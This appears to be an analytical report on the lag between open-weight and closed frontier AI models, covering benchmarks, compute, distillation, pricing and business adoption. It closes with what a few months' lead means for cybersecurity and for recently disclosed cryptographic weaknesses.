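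Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests by training them on similar tasks. Across 17 tests in 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed models where the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score, such as 50%. Tuning probably explains much of the difference, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. Some of it may also arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores.

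Even an accurate test score can leave out things users care about. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 could beat Claude Fable 5 on their selection of tests. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it.

Finally, every estimate leaves out models that the leading labs haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, but the public didn't get a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 on June 9. A comparison of the labs themselves would add these three and a half months to the American lead and subtract however long Chinese labs hold back their own models. scaling01 thinks the Chinese delay is shorter because Chinese labs do less safety testing. Such delays aren't new. OpenAI waited 218 days after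 it finished training GPT-4 to release it.

### Is the lag shrinking?

According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. In the comparison of 17 tests, however, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The two trends start only weeks apart. In late December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which only matched a closed model from the previous winter. In January it released R1, one of the first models to copy OpenAI's new reasoning methods. The lag therefore shrinks rapidly if the trend starts with V3 but grows if it starts with R1.

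Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag moves in cycles. A leading lab finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers measured how long open-weight developers took to match the first strong closed model of each era. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For the agents that followed, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's first strong model and 6 months to match OpenAI's. The researchers say the time halves with each era, but the latest fall is closer to a third than a half, and three eras are very few to project a trend from.

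A lag that is shorter in months may not be smaller in capability, because the frontier now moves faster. The top ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. OpenAI and Anthropic also release models more often. In the reasoning era, leading labs released a model every 120 days on average, so a lag of 8.5 months covered about two releases. In the agent era, they released one every 51 days, so a lag of 4.8 to 6 months covered three or four.

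### How much does training compute explain?

Epoch AI's May 2026 data include training compute estimates for some models. In the table, "Confidence" is Epoch AI's own rating of each estimate.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
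| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5, used about a sixteenth of its training compute and scored 3.5 points lower. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower, and it used about 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored less than a point higher. If these compute estimates are even roughly right, a large advantage in training compute can bring little or no gain in score, and a developer with good methods can come surprisingly close to competitors that use far more.

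OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute, so the sixteenfold ratio could be far off. DeepSeek also had four more months to learn from others. Training compute also excludes experiments, which use most of the compute at AI labs. xAI's result with Grok 4 may therefore reflect how well the company used its chips more than what the chips could have achieved.

### How followers catch up

A developer with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since a method that makes everyone's compute twice as productive leaves a tenfold difference unchanged. *Keeping up with the GPTs* assesses all three by this standard.

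**Inventing better methods.** A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to economize, and DeepSeek has produced important ideas this way, such as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that others later improved. A small lab also risks less money when it tries an unusual design, because its training runs cost far less than a leader's. But researchers need compute to find out which ideas work on a large scale, and the leaders have more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that if either group has an advantage in inventing methods, it is the leaders.

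Developers with less compute can copy methods from the leaders, because researchers change jobs, talk to each other and work backward from what companies publish. Knowing that something is possible also helps a lab decide where to put its effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with much less compute.

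Copying still takes time. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying could replace research. The leaders can also copy from other developers, most easily from those who publish their models and methods.

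Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps followers most, because the leader has no better model to learn from. About 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it.

It is hard to measure how much compute distillation saves. Distilling R1 into smaller models saved a factor of a hundred or more in pre-training compute on a test of competition mathematics, but only several-fold on a test of graduate-level science. OLMo 3, an American open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation can save several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

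Distillation also becomes less effective as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a high-school math competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Followers still have to do some reinforcement learning of their own, and they can't distill a model without access to it. While Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, it protected its lead over followers as well as the partners' security.

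Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that all this probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. It expected the American lead over China to narrow only slightly in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulties in making chips. The leading developers' budgets have kept growing since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and its spending on compute is quadrupling every year.

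### Efficiency helps both sides

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and algorithms. An access effect lets more developers afford to train a model of a given capability, and a performance effect lets each developer train a better model with the same budget. Large developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and the same improvements later make those capabilities affordable for everyone else.

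Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another, and better algorithms make everyone's compute three times as productive each year. If neither buys more chips, the smaller developer can match the larger one's current model after ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. By then the larger developer's effective compute has also grown tenfold, so it is as far ahead as it was at the start.

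If leaders and followers also use five times more compute every year, roughly the growth rate of frontier training runs, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The wait then shrinks to ln(10) / ln(15) years, or about ten months. A four-month lag would correspond to having 40% of the leaders' compute, and an eight-month lag to having a sixth. On these assumptions, followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute have made up for only part of the difference, much as Epoch AI concluded.

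The result depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only seven months behind. Copying and distillation would then explain little about why the observed lags are not longer.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

The access effect applies to using models as well as training them. If the price of a given capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a job that costs $100 with the best model today would cost about $46 to $58 in four months and $10 to $20 in a year. A buyer who can accept a four-month lag would therefore pay about half as much for the same quality of work.

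Individual prices can fall much faster when a follower catches up. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost in January 2025, only months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. The price difference is smaller at the top of the market. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that outscored it on the main Artificial Analysis index at the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so buyers don't always need an open-weight model to get a lower price.

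The hardware needed to reach a given level of performance also shrinks over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A country with no large data centers could therefore run models as good as last year's best on ordinary computers, at least for as many users as it had graphics cards.

Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes the market as a balance between these two effects. Once an open-weight model can do a job, its cost drops sharply. Meanwhile, the best closed models become able to do new and more valuable jobs, so open-weight models are always catching up.

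### What a lag in months means for the work a model can do

By METR's measure, the time horizons of the best models double about every 3.6 months. If followers stay a fixed number of months behind on the same trend, their models can do tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(lag in months / 3.6)

If a developer stays four months behind, its models can therefore handle tasks about 2.2 times shorter than the leading models can. The table applies the formula to 27-hour tasks, the upper end that METR reports for public models.

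| Lag (months) | How many times shorter | Task length when the leader reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 7 | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4 hours |

A follower's model can do two days' work if it lags by three months but only half a day's if it lags by ten, so uncertainty over which tests to trust matters. These figures assume that followers lag as much on long tasks as on the tests behind each estimate. Their lag on real work may be longer if they tune their models to public tests.

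A four-month lag made less difference when progress was slower. When task length doubled every seven months, as it did for several years, leaders could do tasks only 1.5 times as long as followers four months behind could. If the faster pace continues and the lag stays at four months, the ratio will remain 2.2, but the difference in task length will grow tenfold a year, from about 15 hours now to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, a year from now.

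## Does most economic value come from models below the frontier?

Models below the frontier already account for more than half of the AI tokens that American businesses buy. Their share of spending is smaller, and nobody has measured their share of the economic value. A cheaper model is nearly as useful to the buyer as a frontier model on some tasks, but succeeds a third as often on others.

### When the better model is worth its price

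Suppose a task brings the buyer V dollars if the model succeeds and costs F dollars if it fails, perhaps because somebody has to repair the damage from a faulty program. A model that succeeds with probability p and charges c per task then has an expected payoff of

p·V − (1 − p)·F − c

If the cheap model has success rate p₁ and price c₁, and the better model has p₂ and c₂, the better model is worth buying when

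(V + F) × (p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁

V and F add up because every extra success earns the first and avoids the second.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and agents, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of a set of coding tasks from the company's own businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. If a task cost $0.10 with Ergo and $1.00 with Opus, a buyer would pay $0.90 more for a success rate 20 percentage points higher, and would break even at V + F = $0.90 / 0.20 = $4.50. At $60 an hour, $4.50 pays for less than five minutes of a person's time, so Opus would be the better choice for almost any task that would take a programmer a morning.

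Real prices were higher. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo cost $1.41 per task in Amazon's test, which Amazon's cloud division says was a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. Opus would then cost about $14 per task, and the break-even would be about $64, or roughly an hour of a person's time.

The same model can be good enough for one buyer and not for another. Suppose a cheap model reaches 95% on some task, the best model reaches 99%, and the price difference is still $0.90. The break-even rises to $22.50, so someone filing invoices at a dollar apiece should take the cheap model. But if each error sends $1,000 to the wrong account, the better model saves $40 in expected losses for an extra $0.90 per task.

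The gap between the two models also depends on the kind of work. All the scores in the table come from Amazon's release.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding tasks) | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 21.3 | 61.2 |
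| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |

Opus is well ahead of Ergo on three of the four public coding tests in Amazon's release, although results on the fourth, DeepSWE, give a buyer no reason to pay extra for Opus. On the private tasks, whose data Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, Opus leads by 20 points. Amazon has an incentive to favor its own model, so a result this favorable to a competitor is fairly credible, though other companies' work may not resemble Amazon's. On very long tasks, the gap doubles to 40 points. These tasks also use more tokens, which increases the price difference, but a job that would take a person weeks is usually worth much more than one that takes an hour.

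### When two cheap tries beat one expensive one

A buyer who can recognize a failure can try again. Ergo fails 35% of the time, so if failures are independent, it fails twice in a row 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35) and succeeds within two tries 88% of the time. The buyer pays for a second try only when the first fails, so the average cost is $0.135 at the simplified prices. Opus succeeds 85% of the time for $1.00, so Ergo with a retry is cheaper and succeeds slightly more often.

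An analyst note, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), recommends comparing models by the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of the tokens times the expected number of attempts. That gives $0.15 for Ergo and $1.18 for Opus. The formula leaves out the cost of finding out whether an attempt succeeded. If each check costs k, a buyer who keeps trying until the model succeeds pays an average of

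(c + k) / p

The two models then cost the same when

k = (p₁·c₂ − p₂·c₁) / (p₂ − p₁) = (0.65 − 0.085) / 0.20 ≈ $2.83

If a check costs more than $2.83, Opus is the cheaper model because the buyer has fewer failures to check. An automatic software test costs far less than that, but $2.83 pays for less than three minutes of a person's time to read the result. With the costs from Amazon's test, the threshold is about $40, or 40 minutes of a person's time, so Ergo could still be the better buy for a lot of work that people check by hand.

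Assuming that failures are independent makes the cheap model look better than it is, because a model that fails at a problem once is likely to fail at it again. Suppose Ergo can never do a quarter of the tasks and does the rest 87% of the time. Its overall success rate is still 65%, but a second try raises it only to 74%. The buyer would do better to send Ergo's failures to Opus, which would cost an average of $0.45 and succeed between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on how often Ergo can do a task that Opus can't.

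People still seem to direct most of the AI work that businesses buy. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their other spending. Agents working around the clock would produce a flatter pattern. The data don't measure how carefully people check the results.

When a person is involved, the price of the model can be a minor part of the cost. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave Ergo and Opus 5.5 the same podcast transcript to prepare an episode page. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus produced 32 verified links to Ergo's 20 and asked before including a guest's personal details. Bien thought this was worth paying three to five times as much, which is understandable when the difference is less than a dollar. One run of each model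 is weak evidence of how they compare in general.

### The price war of autumn 2026

Developers have been cutting prices quickly. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI released new versions of its Sol and Luna models that halved the cost for its top business customers, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios. The same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Elon Musk's xAI had launched Grok 4.7 as a bargain a day earlier, but the model lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours. OpenAI released another cheap model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Ergo joined the competition at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026). Bien paid $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5.

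The best evidence on what American companies buy comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' AI use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 45% of tokens in September. Most of the growth came from mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series, and some businesses had made a cheaper model the company-wide default. Customers paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens, 41% less than in March.

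Businesses also bought relatively little of the best model. A month after its release, Claude Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. It cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's best model. Ramp's economist concluded that the extra performance was not worth the price to most businesses, though a month is a short time for a large company to change suppliers or budgets.

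Some of these numbers became more dramatic as others repeated them. Fortune (2026) reported that frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, used the same fall in *A Change in AI Strategy* to argue that models had become commodities. Ramp's original post adds that 45% was still higher than the share at the start of July, so the fall was from a brief peak. Tunguz also cites a 50% rise in token use since July alongside the 41% fall in price. Combining the two would imply that spending shrank, but they cover different periods, because the price fall is measured from March.

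The 41% fall is also an average over everything businesses bought. YipitData (2026), a market-data company, attributes a similar decline to price cuts, a shift toward cheaper models and greater use of caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. The last two can lower the average even if no individual model gets cheaper.

AI spending held up better than early headlines suggested. Median spending per employee among Ramp's top 1% of spenders fell 9.7% in August, which may partly reflect summer holidays. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that it rose again in October, when total AI spending reached a new peak, 1.65% above September's. That is slow growth for this industry, and Kharazian (2026) expects in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheap models will threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth.

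Most of these companies still get their cheaper models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Only 6.4% of Ramp's AI-buying customers used platforms that offer open-weight models, and some of those customers may have used the platforms for closed models. Ramp's data support the claim that models below the frontier are good enough for much of the work, but they give less support to the claim that developers with little compute will supply those models.

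### Tokens, spending and value

Open-weight models do much better among companies that build AI into their own software. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from such software to many models. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026) covers June, and *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (Lorica, 2026) cites Vercel's figures for August. The table adds an earlier study of a similar service, OpenRouter. The last column is calculated from the other two.

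| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending | Price per token relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | About a sixth |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | A tenth or less |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | About an eighth |

Open models accounted for more than half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August and about a seventh of the spending. Their share of spending also more than tripled from June, so the growth in their share of tokens is hard to attribute only to nearly free usage.

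Neither column measures economic value. Suppose a company gives AI 100 jobs a day, each using the same number of tokens. Ninety are routine jobs worth $2 each, and a cheap model gets them all right for $0.10 each. The other ten are hard jobs worth $100 each. A frontier model gets 85% of them right at $1.00 per job, and the cheap model would get 65% right.

| Measure | Frontier model's share |
|---|---|
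| Tokens | 10% |
| Spending | 53% |
| Value of the work it does | 83% |
| Value the company would lose without it | 19% |

The frontier model produces $850 of the company's $1,030 in value. If it disappeared, the cheap model would take over the hard jobs and complete 6.5 of them instead of 8.5, so the company would lose only $200, or about 19% of the total. That percentage is the one that matters for the good-enough argument, and no gateway or card company can observe it. It also depends heavily on what the hard jobs are. If they resemble Amazon's very long tasks, on which Opus succeeded 60% of the time and Ergo 20%, the company would lose about half of the value it gets from AI.

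Spending is a poor measure of value because competition sets the prices buyers pay. In the example, the company pays $9 for routine work worth $180. If the cheap model's price halved, its share of spending would fall, but its share of the value would stay the same.

### What OpenRouter can and can't show

The OpenRouter figures for 2025 come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). OpenRouter lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account, so they can switch models easily. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and averaged 90% of the closed models' score on a test of graduate-level science, yet four-fifths of the tokens went to closed models.

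Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which a customer had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. If all those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They estimate that the same switch across the whole market would have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. To get this figure, they took the savings rate from a service that handles just under 1% of the market and applied it to a market size of $35.1 billion, which comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. With other estimates of market size and other ways of matching models, the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

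Customers may have had good reasons not to switch. Nagle and Yue suggest the effort of switching, trust in a brand, wariness of foreign models and lack of information, but they can't tell which mattered most. The benchmarks could also have ranked the models wrongly. A company comparing Ergo and Opus on DeepSWE scores alone would conclude that Opus was worse and more expensive, but that conclusion would have been badly mistaken on Amazon's private tasks.

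Open models can also cost more to use than their token prices suggest, because they can require extra work. In a developer survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaints were about infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough, which supports the good-enough argument about quality.

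OpenRouter once called open models' 30% share of tokens an equilibrium, according to whoisnnamdi's blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Tunguz reports that the share had reached 69% by June 2026, and Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese.

This surge is limited evidence about the whole market. OpenRouter's users are probably price-sensitive and much quicker than other customers to adopt cheap models, according to YipitData. Its data also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, people who pay for a chatbot subscription and anyone running an open model on their own hardware. Nagle and Yue argued in 2025 that this bias made their finding conservative, since customers elsewhere would be even less inclined to use open models. By the same reasoning, a 69% share on OpenRouter overstates how far open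 models have spread.

Counting tokens also introduces distortions. Newly released models attract a burst of testing. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, reached the top of OpenRouter's ranking after its use jumped 172% in a week. Cheap models may also use more tokens for the same job. In Bien's comparison, Ergo generated 23% more output tokens than Opus but produced a result that was 10% shorter.

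As open models have grown, they seem to have replaced mostly cheaper closed models, not the best ones. Tunguz (2026) calculated what share of the tokens for OpenRouter's most popular models went to those that scored more than 10% below the best model available that week. The share was already about 82% in the winter of 2025–26, and it rose only to about 85% by late May.

### Closed models can be the cheap ones

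In October 2026, the data company Village found that closed models were the best choice at nearly every price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) sets 201 budgets for each task, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost, and picks the most capable model that each budget can buy. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of the budgets in June and at 3% by the end of October.

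Village suggests that the leading labs can distill their own best models into cheap ones, which their terms generally forbid competitors from doing. Anthropic released its cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Opus 5.5. The leading labs may also run models at lower cost because they serve so many customers.

The result is less stable and less general than it sounds. Open models held 7% of budgets in June 2025 and 52% in September, as single releases took over a wide range of prices and then lost it. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both came out after Village's snapshot. Including lower and higher budgets raises the open share from 3% to 16%, because tiny open models win the lowest budgets. The method also weights every budget equally, regardless of how many customers spend that amount, and counts the whole budget for the winner even if the runner-up is almost as good.

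Village's finding counts against open models, but hardly against good-enough ones. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, which took most of the budgets from open models, are all cheaper than their makers' best models. A country whose companies buy them gets good AI at a low price but depends on American labs for it.

### What the leading labs' revenue proves

OpenAI and Anthropic earn too much for cheap open models to have taken over the market. Enterprise spending on AI reached $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% to 65% in May, and Anthropic received 70% to 80% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app-building tools. Vercel (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17% that month, but its share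 of spending stayed near 1%.

Some published revenue figures are too high. Tunguz cited annualized revenue of about $70 billion for OpenAI, and slightly more for Anthropic, as evidence that price cuts had won customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that OpenAI's figure was that high because it included the full value of sales through partners. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Anthropic does count partner sales in full, so its total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

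Even accurate revenue totals don't show that the money comes from frontier models, because both companies sell cheaper models too. Among Ramp's customers, OpenAI's flagship accounted for only 23% of spending on OpenAI's models in July. The revenue does show that customers prefer to buy from the labs with the best models, but the reason could be quality, reliability, security paperwork or the software around the model.

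### Does demand move on to harder work?

Ergo passed 65% of Amazon's private coding tasks, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8, both from the previous generation of closed models. A company that was happy with GPT-5.5 could therefore switch to Ergo and get better results. If companies do this, cheap models will gradually take over the market. If they instead give AI harder jobs, they may keep paying for the best model available.

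The break-even formula allows for both. On an old task, the gap in success rates eventually closes, and no sensible buyer pays extra for the best model. On a new task, the best model may succeed 60% of the time and the cheap model 20%, so the best model can justify its higher price even when each success is worth much less to the buyer. Frontier models keep their value only as long as customers find new tasks that are worth paying for and on which the best model has a large lead.

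Some customers are moving toward harder work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), its agent tool, Codex, accounted for 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers used in its two main products by June 2026. Agents write far more per job than chatbots, so their share of jobs must be lower, and OpenAI is describing its own customers. In Interconnects' view, closed models have grown by serving the top end of knowledge work, while open models will spread more slowly through the rest of the economy.

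Vercel's customers paid almost 20% more per token in May than in April, even though use of DeepSeek's cheap models rose sharply, so the average price of other tokens must have risen considerably. In July the overall average fell 13.6%. Vercel reported that a quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30% that month, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. Most of the teams that cut their costs had been paying more than the average, and most of those whose costs rose had been paying less. This looks more like companies matching models to jobs than a general shift toward cheaper or more expensive models. The weak demand for Fable 5 also suggests that customers don't automatically move to the most advanced model.

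Mozilla roughly estimates that both open and closed models can do tasks of less than eight hours, and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. On this view, the frontier's advantage is confined to the narrow band of tasks between those limits, which shifts toward longer tasks over time. But both limits refer to a 50% success rate, and success declines gradually as tasks get longer. A better model will therefore also fail less often on four-hour tasks and will occasionally finish a twenty-hour one.

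### Low profits or low value?

Commoditization happens when rival products become interchangeable, so customers choose by price and profit margins shrink. Models can still be useful when their developers make little profit. Nagle and Yue calculate that if every customer with a cheaper and better open alternative had switched, sellers would have lost about 70% of their revenue. The customers would have had the same work done and saved that money.

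Open weights encourage competition because many companies can run the same model. In 2025, 16 providers offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Some licenses limit this competition. Ergo's requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Amazon before selling access to the model. Fried points out that Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it also makes money from running it. Some of the profit may therefore shift from companies that train models to companies that own the chips.

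Prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, depending on the model. Mozilla calls this the first such increase for an open model. Perhaps DeepSeek had been charging too little to cover its costs, or didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

Developers and investors disagree about who will keep the profits. Tunguz expects them to go to whoever controls the software that customers use, and thinks a small lead on benchmarks will earn little. Lorica, who admits to a bias toward open source, predicts that open models will win, but says they could end up with most of the users while closed models take most of the profits, as happened with Android and Apple phones.

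Falling prices already cost the leading labs money. Anthropic says price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The loss means that investors are paying for part of the next frontier model, though it doesn't show that customers get little from OpenAI's models. Investors will get their money back only if enough customers have work that cheaper models can't do.

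## When is a lead of a few months decisive?

A lead of a few months is decisive if the leader can use it to do something lasting before followers catch up. That is rare in ordinary business, where a company that waits half a year can usually get a model that does the same job for less. It is more likely in conflicts between attackers and defenders, and a lead would matter most if the leader's AI sped up the development of its own successors.

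### Thresholds, contests and compounding

Some uses of AI, such as sorting invoices, need only a fixed level of ability. In these threshold uses, a country that follows later loses only the value it would have gained during the delay. If a use is worth the same amount every month for ten years, a country that gets it six months late misses 5% of the value.

In a contest, the better system wins, so no fixed level of capability is enough. A program that guarded a network well against last year's attackers may fail against this year's. Even a narrow lead can matter a great deal, especially if the loser gets no second chance. A trading firm that loses money can buy a better model and try again, but a government can't take back its secrets once an enemy has read them.

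A use of AI is compounding if the current model helps build the next one. The main example is AI that does AI research. A developer with a better model might improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs, so a lead of a few months would grow.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Hacking can be either a threshold use or a contest. Breaking into an old, neglected system requires only a good-enough model, but an attacker and a defender who search the same software for unknown flaws are in a race.

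In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for hacking, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was as capable as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That gap is longer than the four months it had measured across all abilities in May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

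CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, but only as good overall as one from December 2025. In its tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of Epoch AI's result. The three studies used different tests and models, and together they give no clear sign that the lag in hacking is growing.

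Uren (2026) argued on the website Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Anthropic's Mythos moot. If freely available models can soon do much the same damage, restricting one frontier model achieves little. This is a good argument about threshold attacks. Epoch AI supported it in October with the finding that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacker didn't need the best model, because a published fix shows where the flaw is.

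The argument is weaker for flaws that nobody has published, because a delay gives defenders time to fix them. Suppose the leader finds a flaw and tells the software's maker at once. Users take M months to install the fix, and a follower finds the same flaw L months after the leader. The follower can attack for M − L months, or not at all if L is longer than M. With a lead of 6.5 months, software that updates itself within weeks is safe from the follower's attack, but a hospital that takes a year to replace a machine is exposed for 5.5 months instead of 12.

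This works only if attackers can't learn about the flaw from the fix. If they can, L shrinks to almost nothing for anyone who hasn't updated, so the lead protects only those who get the fix quickly.

The rival is much worse off if the leader keeps the flaw secret and uses it. The rival needs L months to discover the flaw and another M months to fix its own systems, so it is exposed for L + M months. With the same lead of six and a half months and a three-month repair, it is exposed for nine and a half months. Half a year's delay therefore does a country little harm if the leader shares what it finds, but could do a lot if the leader is hostile.

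AI companies describe their lead as time to prepare. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning implies that they expect attackers to get similar abilities soon.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

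The clearest case of a few months' lead producing knowledge that others lack came at the end of 2026. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported that Claude Mythos Preview helped its researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

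The next findings did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. But they now plan to switch to those standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

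On December 2, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency (NSA) said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

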